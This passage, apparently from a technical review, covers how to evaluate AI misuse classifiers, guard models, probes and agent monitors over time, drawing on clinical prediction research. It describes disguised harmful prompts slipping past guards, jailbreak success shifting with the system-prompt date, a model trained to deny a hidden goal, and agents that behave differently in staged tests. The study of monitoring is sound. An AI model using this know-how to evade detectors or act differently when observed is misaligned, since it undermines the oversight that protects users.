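An outsider who cannot see a detector's training data cannot search it for copies of the test prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, looked for indirect evidence by testing ten publicly available guard models, which are language models that act as misuse classifiers, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. All nine guards in Young's table of this comparison did worse on the new prompts, by 6.5 to 57.2 percentage points.

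The margin of error for the new prompts is about 8 points, so chance cannot explain Qwen3Guard's fall. A buyer should therefore not take a high score on public prompts as evidence that a guard will catch harmful requests written in a different style.

Young acknowledges that the study's data cannot prove that the public prompts had leaked into training. The new prompts also differ from the public ones in style. Many public prompts are open requests for something harmful, such as malware, while many of the new ones are disguised as business or research requests. In one example, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the company's vendor database. A guard might allow that request because its wording is not plainly harmful, whether or not the guard had memorised the public prompts.

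The proportion of harmful prompts also rose, from about 62% of the public set to 93% of the new one. This can affect accuracy, which combines errors on harmful and harmless prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B allowed 97.3% of all harmless prompts but caught only 21.8% of harmful ones. If those two rates had been the same in both sets, its accuracy would still have fallen by about 24 points, compared with an actual fall of 26. For Qwen3Guard, by the same calculation, the higher proportion of harmful prompts accounts for only about 3 of the 57 points.

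This is also not a test of performance over time, because Young does not compare the dates of the prompts with the dates of the guards' training data. A researcher could separate the effects of style and memorisation by writing new prompts in the style of the public ones. If Qwen3Guard caught these about as often as the originals, style would explain most of the drop. If it missed many of them, leakage would be more likely.

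Researchers also look for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its knowledge cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) made this comparison for eight models, using mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months, and found no drop after the cutoff. The lack of a drop could mean that there was no leakage or that the comparison was too insensitive to detect it.

### Gaps between training and testing

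Developers sometimes need to leave a gap between the training and test periods and use no data from it. Suppose a user sends a prompt on 28 March and a reviewer labels it on 15 April. If the test period starts on 1 April, a developer who trains on that label is using information that did not exist at that point. Related cases can also fall on both sides of the cut-off, such as when an attacker sends 50 variants of a prompt between 30 March and 3 April.

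If labels take H days to arrive, a model making predictions on day t can train only on cases from day t − H or earlier. In a mathematical analysis, *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, Li (2026) proposes a gap of H days plus two to three times the period over which neighbouring cases depend on each other.

Li also tested validation methods on pure noise, where the correct result is no predictive ability. Five-fold cross-validation gave a correlation of 0.32 between predictions and outcomes when the data were shuffled, but 0.004 when each fold was an unbroken block of time. Both versions trained on the same amount of data from after the test cases, so the false correlation came from training on cases very close in time to the test cases.

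Gaps in published work range from minutes to months:

- *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026), on alerts from a system that detects network intrusions, removes everything within 30 minutes of the split.
- *MarathonTS* (2026) leaves 168 hours between periods of hourly data, to match the longest label delay and the longest stretch of past data that its models use.
- *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland* leaves three months before each prediction period.
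- *Uncertainty Quantification and Interpretability for Clinical Trial Approval Prediction* has no fixed gap. Every trial in the training data must finish before the split date, and every trial in the test data must start after it.

None of these works sets a minimum gap for AI detectors, but their reasoning still applies. The gap should cover the labelling delay and the usual length of an attack campaign. If the training labels were all final by the cut-off date, it only needs to cover the campaign length. A developer can also keep all prompts from one account, conversation or agent run on the same side of the split, which keeps many related cases from appearing in both training and test data without a long gap. An unnecessarily long gap leaves the detector's performance in its first weeks unmeasured.

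### The test window and rolling-origin evaluation

The test window must be long enough to contain a useful number of harmful cases. One of the Android datasets that Chow and colleagues examined had only 75 apps for December 2016, and leaving out that month raised one classifier's average score from 0.46 to 0.49. The window should also cover whole weeks, since weekday and weekend users may differ. But a long window can hide change, as when recall of 90% in the first month and 50% in the third averages out at 70%. Developers should choose the window before they see any results, and should start a new one when the company replaces the monitored model.

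Training and testing compete for the same data. Let α be the smallest share of the data that any training run uses, and β the share that the test periods cover. Li proves that if all training cases come before all test cases, then

α + β ≤ 1.

With a label delay of H in a dataset of length T, the limit falls to 1 − H/T. If a developer has twelve months of data and a one-month label delay, and wants to test on six of those months, at most five months remain for the first training run.

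Rolling-origin evaluation makes the most of such a dataset. The "origin" is the day on which the developer pretends to be standing. With data from January to December, the procedure is:

1. Set the first origin at 30 June.
2. Build the detector using only labels that existed by that day, which cover cases up to 31 May. Repeat every step, including the choice of version and threshold.
3. Freeze the detector and test it on July.
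4. Move the origin to 31 July, build the detector again with June's cases added, and test it on August.
5. Continue until the last round, which trains on January to October and tests on December.
6. Report the result for each month, then the mean and the spread.

The developer can let the training window grow, as here, or keep its length fixed by dropping the oldest month each round. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of sales forecasting, notes that most practitioners prefer a growing window because it uses all the history. A fixed window gives every round about the same amount of training data, so a later round cannot do better just because it had more data.

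Testing in several rounds guards against the temporal luck that Chow and colleagues found in Android tests, but it also makes leakage harder for outsiders to spot. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that one round's test data properly become training data in later rounds, so a reviewer cannot treat every overlap as a mistake. A developer can help by saving a list of the cases used in each round.

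### The date in the system prompt

Testing in a later month can change a model's input even when users behave as before. Many language models come with a chat template, code that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. Some templates insert the current date into the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's message. Zahran and colleagues tested six models on four benchmarks and changed only that date. Switching between two dates in the 2024–2026 range changed a median of 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or the reverse, although overall accuracy typically moved by only about 2 percentage points.

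They then re-ran 786 stored jailbreaks that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B when the date was set to 26 April 2026. With the same date, all 786 succeeded again. With each of nine other dates from 2024 to 2026, between 68% and 85% succeeded. More than half failed on at least one of eight randomly chosen dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight.

The collection contains only attacks that succeeded on the original date, so changing the date can only turn successes into failures. The researchers had already left out 206 attacks that narrowly passed the threshold for success, so the losses are not limited to borderline cases. If a developer re-runs old jailbreaks and fewer work, the model has not necessarily become safer. Changing the date can also change the labels in a test that counts a prompt as harmful only if the attack succeeds.

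The date affected activation probes too. Zahran and colleagues set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts at the April date, then scored 2,556 held-out prompts with other dates. The table shows the averages for their simpler type of probe.

| Date in the system prompt | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 26 April 2026, as in training | 2.4% | 1.0% |
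| Nine other dates in 2024–2026 | 1.4–2.6% | 0.8–1.3% |
| Eight dates in mid-December or mid-January | 3.7–4.4% | 0.55–0.60% |

The researchers picked the eight December and January dates because these changed the model's output most. The probes still caught almost all the jailbreaks, which the table counts separately from plainly harmful prompts. The results come from one small model, and the averages cover only the deeper half of its layers, which the researchers chose after seeing the results.

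In a comparison between April and December, a change of this size could be mistaken for drift. To check, a developer can score the April prompts twice, once with the April date and once with the December date. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date and recording it with every result. None of the eleven evaluation packages they examined did this by default. To estimate live performance, a developer still needs to use the date that the live system would insert.

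### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a misuse classifier on prompts and replies up to 31 March, sets its threshold on May traffic, and replaces the monitored model on 1 July. In August, the company logs an attack that someone had posted on a forum in February. The cut-off date is 31 May, because the threshold was set on traffic up to that day. Pretraining does not affect this date, because the classifier's underlying language model came out the year before.

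| Test cases | Later data? | What they can show |
|---|---|---|
| April traffic | No | Whether the classifier has overfitted its training examples |
| May traffic | No | Little, because the company chose the threshold to suit these cases |
| June traffic | Yes | Performance in the first month, with the old watched model |
| July and August traffic | Yes | Performance with the new watched model |
| The February attack, logged in August | Only as traffic | Recall on August traffic, but not on new attacks |
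| An attack that first appeared in August | Yes | Recall on new attacks, with the new watched model |

The threshold reflects conditions in May, so a test on April traffic shows how the classifier would have performed in the past, even though the company did not train on that traffic.

Evaluators should also check whether the training data contain a copy of the February attack. If there is a copy, the August case shows only that the classifier still recognises something it has already learned. Otherwise, the case is a fair test on an unfamiliar attack, but it does not show how the classifier handles attacks invented after May.

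The company should report June's results separately from those for July and August, because a change in recall could come from the new model being monitored. If the company resets the threshold on July traffic to suit that model, the cut-off date moves to 31 July and only August traffic still counts as later data.

### A scale for reviewers

Medicine offers a precedent for grading validations. In *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022) graded all but one of 245 tests of models that predict recovery from brain injury. They called 35 tests "related" because they matched the original study, 45 "moderately related" because the setting differed, and 164 "distantly related" because the criteria for including patients or the measurement of the outcome differed.

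Those grades describe how much the new patients differ from the old ones. A reviewer of a detector also needs to know whether information could have leaked. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes fresh data from after a model's cutoff, and questions about the future, as stronger safeguards than statistical searches for memorised text. It also recommends that researchers list any remaining ways that leakage could occur. The scale below applies the same approach to detectors. To earn a grade, a test must meet the conditions for that grade and for every lower grade, starting from grade 1.

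| Grade | Condition | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | The split is random, or the dates are unknown | Leakage of every kind |
| 1: nominal | The company logged every test case after the last training example | The developer set the threshold or chose the version using the test period |
| 2: by use | Every test case is also later than the last data or label correction that the developer used | Copies, and old attacks that the company logged late |
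| 3: by case | Attacks first appeared after that date, the developer has removed copies and related cases, and any necessary gap is in place | Exposure during the language model's pretraining |
| 4: by model | Attacks first appeared after the release of any language model that the detector contains or reads | Choices about the test made after seeing the results |
| 5: full | The developer froze the detector and wrote down the test plan before the cases arose | Wrong dates or labels |

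The grade a test needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. Grade 2 is enough for a claim about false alarms on current traffic, since repeated prompts are part of that traffic. A claim that a detector catches new attacks needs grade 3, or grade 4 if the detector relies on a language model. Harmless and harmful test cases may have different grades, so a reviewer should grade them separately.

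Young's comparison gets grade 0 as a test over time because the relevant dates are unknown. The main test by Huang and colleagues gets grade 2. Their version without returning patients comes close to grade 3, but they left no gap between December 2023 and January 2024, so the outcomes of some patients in the training data could have extended into the test period.

A test with a high grade may still be undemanding, because later cases may closely resemble the old ones. *Predicting prolonged work absence due to musculoskeletal disorders* checks for this by training a second model to tell development cases from test cases, and the same check would work for detectors. If the second model's AUC is close to 0.5, the two sets are very similar, and a good result gives little evidence of how the detector would perform under drift.

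## Labelling the later data and collecting enough of it

Later data are of little use until someone labels them. Harmful cases are rare, their labels arrive late, and reviewers usually read only the traffic the detector flags.

Suppose a misuse classifier scores 10 million exchanges in a month, and 1 in 100,000 is harmful. With a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful exchanges and about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewers must read about 106 flagged exchanges for each harmful one they confirm. The five harmful exchanges it misses are among almost 10 million unflagged ones, or about one in two million. A reviewer who read 10,000 unflagged exchanges at random would have about a 0.5% chance of finding any of the five.

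### Why reviewing only the flags hides the misses

If reviewers read only the cases the classifier flagged, every attack they confirm is one it caught, so its recall appears to be 100% even if it caught only 20 of 100 attacks. Medical statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result influences who gets the definitive examination.

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* (El Chamieh, Vielh and Chevret, 2022) corrects for this bias in a breast cancer test that examines cells drawn through a needle. Histology, which examines a tissue sample, gives the definitive diagnosis, but doctors order it mainly when the needle test, a scan or a physical examination looks suspicious. When the researchers used both histology and follow-up scans to identify cancers, the needle test's recall was 97%. But 632 tumours with a negative needle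 test had no histology. Recall fell to 86% when the researchers used the Begg–Greenes method, which assumes that these tumours were malignant as often as the negative ones that did have histology (24 of 139).

The correction probably goes too far. Doctors had often sent those 139 tumours for histology because something else looked wrong. Follow-up scans found cancer in only one of 472 tumours with a negative needle test, whereas the assumed rate implies about 80. An AI company would have the same problem if its reviewers picked unflagged exchanges that looked suspicious. If they read no unflagged exchanges, the company could not make the correction. The bias can also be small. Correcting for it lowered recall only slightly in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, a comparison of prostate cancer screening tests.

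Labelling delays make recall for recent months look higher than it was. Reviewers may judge a flagged prompt within days, but a company may not learn of a missed attack until someone publishes the method months later. Recall for June can therefore look higher when measured in July than in December. To compare June with September, a developer should measure recall for each month after the same delay.

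### Reviewing a sample of unflagged traffic

The most direct remedy is to review a sample of the unflagged traffic, taking a larger share of the exchanges with higher scores. The developer then weights each reviewed exchange by the number of exchanges it represents. If reviewers read one in ten exchanges within a given score range, each attack they find there counts as ten.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinSieve*, describe such a system at Pinterest, where a model either passes an image post or sends it to human reviewers. Reviewers also audit a sample of the passed posts. If q is the probability that a post receives a review, then

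estimated miss rate = (sum of 1/q over bad posts found among those passed) ÷ (sum of 1/q over all bad posts found).

This works only if the company records q for every post. Gao and colleagues also cap extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier. But the largest weights belong to passed posts, so capping them tends to make the estimated miss rate too low.

Sampling by score can save many labels. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in a central bank's records of its contacts with firms. Sampling from ten score bands instead of at random reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide cases into groups and sample more heavily from the cases in each group that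 the model seems most likely to have got wrong. In a test on handwritten digits, where the classifier misclassified 1% of images, the method's mean squared error with 100 labels was about a ninth of random sampling's.

Sampling by score saves less labelling when the scores are misleading. On a breast cancer dataset, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro found that sampling by score alone did slightly worse than random sampling. Successfully disguised harmful prompts cause the same problem, because they get low scores and are therefore unlikely to be reviewed.

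Low-scoring cases must keep some chance of review, because weighting cannot make up for cases that had no chance of selection. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes another Pinterest system, which adds a small constant to every risk score before sampling. In a simulation, the estimates stayed unbiased as the scores became less accurate, but the confidence intervals became up to 63% wider. An ageing detector's scores can therefore still guide the sampling, although the developer will need more labels to keep the estimates as precise.

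When attacks are very rare, even a well-designed sample gives an erratic estimate. The table divides the 10 million exchanges into three score bands and assumes that reviewers read every flagged exchange and 20,000 unflagged ones.

| Score band | Exchanges | Attacks | Reviewed | Weight | Attacks found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,095 | 95 | 10,095 | 1 | 95 |
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 4 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.4 |
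| All lower scores | 9,889,905 | 1 | 10,000 | 989 | 0.001 |

About two times in three, the reviewers would find no missed attacks and would estimate recall at 100%. Finding one missed attack just below the threshold would lower the estimate to 90%, and finding one in the lowest band would lower it to 9%. The method suits detectors that miss many attacks, or products where harmful use is more common.

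Reviewers' mistakes can also distort the estimate. Dobi and colleagues use a language model as the labeller and calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks the rules and the labeller has a false positive rate of 0.1%, roughly half the violations it reports will be false. In the table's example, the same error rate would produce about 20 false "missed attacks". Ten of them would be in the lowest band, where each counts as 989 missed attacks, so the estimated recall would be about 1%.

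Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) ÷ (r − f),

where f is the labeller's false positive rate and r its recall. When f is almost as large as the measured prevalence, a tiny error in f can make the answer negative. Having experts reread all 20 apparent misses would be cheap and much more reliable.

### Planted cases and second detectors

A company can also plant attacks in its traffic and count how many the detector flags. Because the company knows the correct labels in advance, it does not have to search for attacks the detector missed. Hollinsworth and colleagues took a similar approach when they tested their deception probe on a model trained to deny a hidden goal.

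The result applies only to the kinds of attack that the company plants. Google DeepMind's selected probe missed far more of the attacks rewritten by a language model than of the known jailbreaks, so the reported recall would depend largely on which of those two sets the company planted. The planted cases also have to be new, because a frozen classifier gives the same text the same score every month. Replanting an old set only checks that the system is still running. With agent monitors, the agent may recognise a staged scenario and behave differently.

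A second detector can find attacks that the first one missed. Suppose it catches 60 attacks, 57 of which the first had also flagged. If the two detectors miss attacks independently, the first one's recall is about 57/60, or 95%. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

The misses are unlikely to be independent, because a disguise that fools one text classifier will often fool another. If there were 50 further attacks that neither detector could recognise, the estimate would still be 95%, but the first detector's true recall could be as low as 63% (95 of 150). The second detector should therefore rely on different evidence. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) built one that separates a suspected jailbreak from the harmful question it contains. It then attaches the jailbreak to other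 harmful questions and checks whether a language model answers them. This detector caught some new kinds of attack that their trained classifier missed, but its false positive rate was 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms in 10 million exchanges.

Users' behaviour is another source of evidence. OpenAI uses reasoning models to look for signs in users' reactions, including unconscious ones, that a model has done something wrong. These signs could help test a deception probe or an agent monitor, since the user is often the victim. They are less useful for misuse, because an attacker who gets the answer they wanted has no reason to complain. Dobi and colleagues note that some users do not report prohibited content because they were looking for it.

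### How many attacks a test needs

If a detector misses none of n independent attacks, its true miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 attacks, the limit is about 1%, because a detector that misses 1% of attacks would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time. Smaller samples leave much more uncertainty. Anthropic reported a 17% miss rate for Claude Code's monitor based on 52 dangerous commands, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

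Comparing two periods takes more cases. If recall is p₁ in one period and p₂ in the other, the number of attacks needed in each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets a two-sided significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To tell 98% recall from 95%, the formula gives 585 independent attacks per period and a slightly more exact version gives 588, so a developer should plan for about 590. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% takes about 435 per period, and detecting a fall from 95% to 80% takes about 75.

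The company in the example receives 100 attacks a month, so collecting 590 for each period would take six months of traffic, even if it could find every attack. With one month's attacks in each period, the smallest fall in recall it could reliably detect would be from 95% to about 82%. Measuring small changes will usually require planted attacks.

### Clinical guidance and very low false positive rates

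Clinical researchers have long used the rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 events, meaning patients who had the predicted outcome, and usually the same number of patients without it. In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) tested six published models on samples of different sizes from a large dataset. They concluded that at least 100 events are needed, and ideally 200 or more.

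Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, treat the rule as only a starting point, because precision also depends on the model and the patients. They ask researchers to choose the measures they care about, state the values they expect, and decide how wide each confidence interval may be. Researchers then calculate a sample size for each measure and use the largest.

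One of their examples is a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients with COVID-19, 43% of whom are expected to deteriorate. Estimating the c-statistic would take 347 patients, but estimating the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme, would take 949, including 408 who deteriorate (events). With only 100 events, the observed risk for a given prediction could vary by 20 to 25 percentage points from one study to another. With 408, it mostly varied by 5 to 15 points.

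Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, add formulas for models that give a yes-or-no answer. For recall, the total sample is

N = recall × (1 − recall) ÷ (SE² × prevalence),

where SE, the standard error, is the width of the 95% confidence interval divided by 3.92. With an expected recall of 95% and an interval 10 points wide, a test needs 73 harmful cases. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, a random sample would need 7.3 million exchanges to contain that many.

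Whittle and colleagues warn that the simple intervals behind these formulas are unreliable in small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. In their example, the same COVID-19 model has an expected recall of 98.8% at a low threshold, and the formula gives a required sample of only 42 patients, 19 of whom deteriorate. Even if the model caught all 19, its true miss rate could be as high as 15%. This matters little in the clinical example, because estimating calibration requires a much larger sample anyway. A detector that only returns "block" or "allow" has no calibration to measure, so its developer might collect only 19 attacks.

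The clinical rule also fails when the operator sets the threshold for a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, a test on 100 harmless prompts will probably produce no false alarms, but that result would show only that the rate is below about 3%, or 30 times the target. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within about a fifth of its value, a developer needs around 100 false alarms and therefore about 100,000 harmless prompts.

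The threshold is uncertain too. A developer who has 10,000 harmless prompts and wants to flag 0.1% of them will place the threshold at the tenth-highest score. Only ten prompts score that high, so the true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.17%. Part of an apparent change between two periods may therefore come from the choice of threshold. The developer should freeze the threshold and report both recall and the false positive rate for each period.

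### Attacks that share a template

These calculations assume that the attacks are independent, but attacks that share a template are not. Piet and colleagues describe a popular jailbreak that ended with a placeholder for the user's question. A detector that recognises such a template will probably catch every copy.

Survey statisticians handle such groups with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of attacks per template. The correlation ρ is 0 if attacks from the same template are no more alike in outcome than any others, and 1 if the detector always catches all of them or misses all of them. Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

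Suppose a developer tests 600 attacks, 30 from each of 20 templates, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 600 attacks carry about as much information as 39 independent ones. If the detector misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is about 7%, compared with 0.5% for 600 independent attacks.

Adding templates helps much more than adding attacks from the same templates. At the same correlation, a test equivalent to 590 independent attacks would need about 9,100 attacks at 30 per template, but only 885 at two per template. ρ is hard to know, and it can't be estimated from a test with no misses. A cautious developer can assume that it is 1 and count templates instead of attacks. The same problem affects false alarms when many harmless commands come from one user or one agent run.

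### Disputed labels and changing policies

Experts often disagree about labels. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52. The median kappa between pairs of radiologists was 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

A few wrong labels can make a detector seem to have declined. Suppose a detector's recall is 98%, but 3% of the prompts reviewers labelled as attacks in the later period are harmless. If the detector correctly lets those prompts through, its measured recall will be 95%. Detecting a drop from 98% to 95% takes 590 attacks per period, but collecting more attacks would not remove a drop caused by wrong labels.

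Reviewers should not see the detector's verdict, because it may influence theirs. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, recommend checking that researchers determined every patient's outcome in a similar way and without knowing the predictors. For detectors, the reviewer has to read the prompt but doesn't need to see the score. *Counting the Uncounted* withheld the model's probabilities from its reviewers and shuffled the order of the reports. If a language model does the labelling, it should be a different model from the detector, or the two may make the same mistakes.

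Developers also need a rule for unclear cases. The breast cancer study had 154 needle tests that were neither positive nor negative. Recall was 97.0% when these were excluded, 84.8% when they were treated in the least favourable way and 97.4% in the most favourable. The uncertainty there was in the test results, but developers can calculate the same kind of range for disputed labels. Excluding every disputed prompt is likely to overstate the detector's performance, because prompts that experts disagree about are often hard for classifiers too.

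Policies on acceptable use may change between the two periods. Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a prompt never changes, which keeps their comparison simple but rules out this kind of drift. Dobi and colleagues save the policy version used for each label and periodically relabel old content so that they can compare periods.

Relabelling old traffic lets a developer separate the effect of a policy change from the effect of a change in traffic. Suppose recall was 95% on March traffic under the March policy and 78% on June traffic under a stricter June policy. If recall on the March traffic is 80% after relabelling it under the June policy, then 15 of the 17 points come from the policy change and two from the change in traffic. The detector then needs examples of what the company now prohibits, and newer examples of the old attacks would help little.

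To relabel the March data under the new policy, the developer needs a new weighted sample of that month's traffic. Relabelling only the cases that reviewers called harmful would miss most of the requests that the policy newly prohibits. Those requests were acceptable in March, so most of them will be among prompts that reviewers called harmless or never read. The developer can draw the new sample only if it kept the text of the prompts and their scores.

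## How clinical prediction models lose accuracy over time

Medical researchers have tracked declining model accuracy over much longer periods than AI researchers have for their detectors. Hospitals record deaths and complications whether or not anyone uses a prediction model, so researchers can freeze a model and test it on patients from the following ten years in a single study. In most of these studies, the model still ranks patients about as well as before, but its predicted probabilities move further from the observed rates of death and complications.

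*Perioperative risk scores* distinguishes two kinds of calibration error. Predictions can be too high or too low on average, which researchers check by comparing the average predicted risk with the overall event rate. They can also be too extreme or too moderate, which the calibration slope measures. The ideal slope is 1, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, as when a model predicts a risk of nearly 100% for a group of patients but only 75% of them have the outcome. Calibration drift is a change in either kind of error over time.

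### Kidney injury and heart surgery

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models that predict whether a hospital patient will develop a kidney injury. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. AUC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model came to overestimate the risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with a kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. An average prediction that stayed at 7.7% would have been about a quarter too high by the end.

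The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest (a combination of many decision trees) and the neural network. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimate to the falling injury rate, and the differences between models to changes in how strongly each predictor was associated with injury. In a thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days of admission. There, a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients drifted about as little as the random forest, so low drift is not limited to complex models.

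EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Van Calster and colleagues summarise a study that applied it to 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. The last row of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| | Start of period | End of period |
|---|---|---|
| Observed mortality | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Average predicted mortality | 5.6% | 7.6% |
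| Observed ÷ expected | 0.73 | 0.37 |

Observed mortality fell by about a third while the mortality predicted by EuroSCORE rose by about a third, so the ratio of observed to predicted mortality halved. AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. Patients had become older, and more of them had recently had a heart attack, which raised their scores. Surgeons may also have become more willing to operate as anaesthesia and surgical care improved. EuroSCORE included the extra risk factors but had no input for the improvements in care.

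By 2011, EuroSCORE's predictions would have been a misleading benchmark. A hospital with half as many deaths as predicted would have looked excellent, even though its ratio of observed to predicted deaths (0.5) would have been worse than the overall ratio (0.37).

### Cases in which ranking also got worse

AUC can fall as a model ages. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2022) used English medical records to predict heart failure, stroke and coronary heart disease within five years. For each condition, the researchers trained seven models on patients whose follow-up began in 2000 or earlier, then tested them on patients from each year up to 2010. AUC fell for all the models as the gap between training and test years widened, and it fell more for heart failure and stroke than for coronary heart disease.

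The random forests and BEHRT, a deep learning model that processes a patient's medical history in chronological order, lost more AUC than the established risk scores. BEHRT still had the highest AUC and the best calibration. Davis and colleagues had found complex models more stable, but that finding concerned calibration, so neither study shows which type of model deteriorates less overall.

When Li and colleagues then retrained the models every year, AUC varied by less than 2% across the test years, but calibration hardly improved. They attribute the remaining miscalibration to changes in how common the diseases were, especially heart failure, which retraining did not correct for. The delay in obtaining labels probably also contributed. Five-year outcomes take five years to observe, so a model tested on patients from 2005 could learn only from patients who entered before 2000, when the event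 rate was different.

These declines may be larger or smaller in the general population. Li and colleagues excluded patients whose records ended within five years if they had not developed the disease by then, which removed about two thirds of those otherwise eligible.

Evidence from models in daily use is rarer. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table shows the results from validation, the first six months of use and the period afterwards.

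| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: poor outcome after a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the calibration slope fell markedly in the first six months while AUC barely changed. Monitoring only AUC would have delayed detection of the problem by months. System D lost AUC from the start, however, so calibration is not a reliable early warning for every model.

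Some of the drop from validation to early use may not be decay, because validation results can overstate a model's initial accuracy. The later drop in AUC, from the first six months to the following period, is better evidence of change over time. It was 0.03 or 0.04 in three of the systems and 0.01 in system C.

Kopanitsa found that calibration worsened as more inputs went missing or arrived late, such as laboratory results still pending when the model ran. Changes in patients' demographics had little association with this decline. These correlations come from four anonymous systems in one organisation, but they suggest a cause that comparing patient populations would not reveal.

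Other studies found declines over only a few years. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews one that tested four hospital mortality models on 1.83 million Maryland discharge records. The models remained useful for more than a year and then gradually declined, a decline that ten-fold cross-validation had not predicted.

### Why ranking often survives

Many changes in medicine shift most patients' risk in the same direction. If better treatment halves every patient's odds of dying, a frozen model overestimates every patient's risk, but the patients stay in the same order, so AUC hardly changes. AUC falls when the change is uneven, for example when a symptom that used to indicate high risk becomes easy to treat.

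Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) call the first kind "level drift" and the second "structural drift" in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*. They divided 25,344 admissions to Polish intensive care units from 2010 to 2020 into five consecutive groups of equal size. They then ran a rolling-origin evaluation, training on a growing set of earlier admissions and testing on later ones.

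AUC on the four unseen groups was 0.759, 0.752, 0.781 and 0.795, and the calibration slopes stayed between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last group, the model predicted mortality of 44.4%, but observed mortality was 40.5%. Re-estimating the baseline risk would correct this kind of error without changing the predictors' weights.

The individual predictors were much less stable than the model. The association with death changed significantly over time for 22 of 48 characteristics. High blood pressure was at first associated with slightly lower risk and later with higher risk, as the share of patients with a recorded diagnosis rose from 37.5% to 61.1%. Liberski and colleagues suggest that the model remained stable because such changes partly cancelled each other out. Much of the change in these associations also came from changes in the patients and in the participating hospitals, whose number fell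 from 29 to 15.

A model can get worse while its AUC stays steady, because AUC also depends on how much the patients differ from one another. A more varied set of patients can raise it, and a more similar set can lower it. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the median in new data to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from testing on people who were more alike.

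Some models hardly drift. *Using population-wide electronic health records for timely contemporary assessment of cardiovascular disease* (Petitjean, Keene and colleagues, 2026) tested the SCORE2 family of heart-risk models on 26.5 million people in England to find out whether the COVID-19 pandemic had made the models inaccurate. They overestimated risk by 3% to 4% in men and 8% to 14% in women, and the researchers concluded that the pandemic had created no need to adjust them. SCORE2 predicts risk over ten years, but the study followed people for two years, so the ten-year rates it used for comparison were estimates.

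AI detectors would most plausibly follow the clinical pattern when a change affects all cases similarly. For example, a new system prompt might shift all of a probe's scores by a similar amount. Attackers affect cases unevenly because they rewrite harmful prompts to resemble harmless ones. This changes the order of the scores, so the stable AUC of many clinical models gives little reason to expect a misuse classifier's AUC to remain stable.

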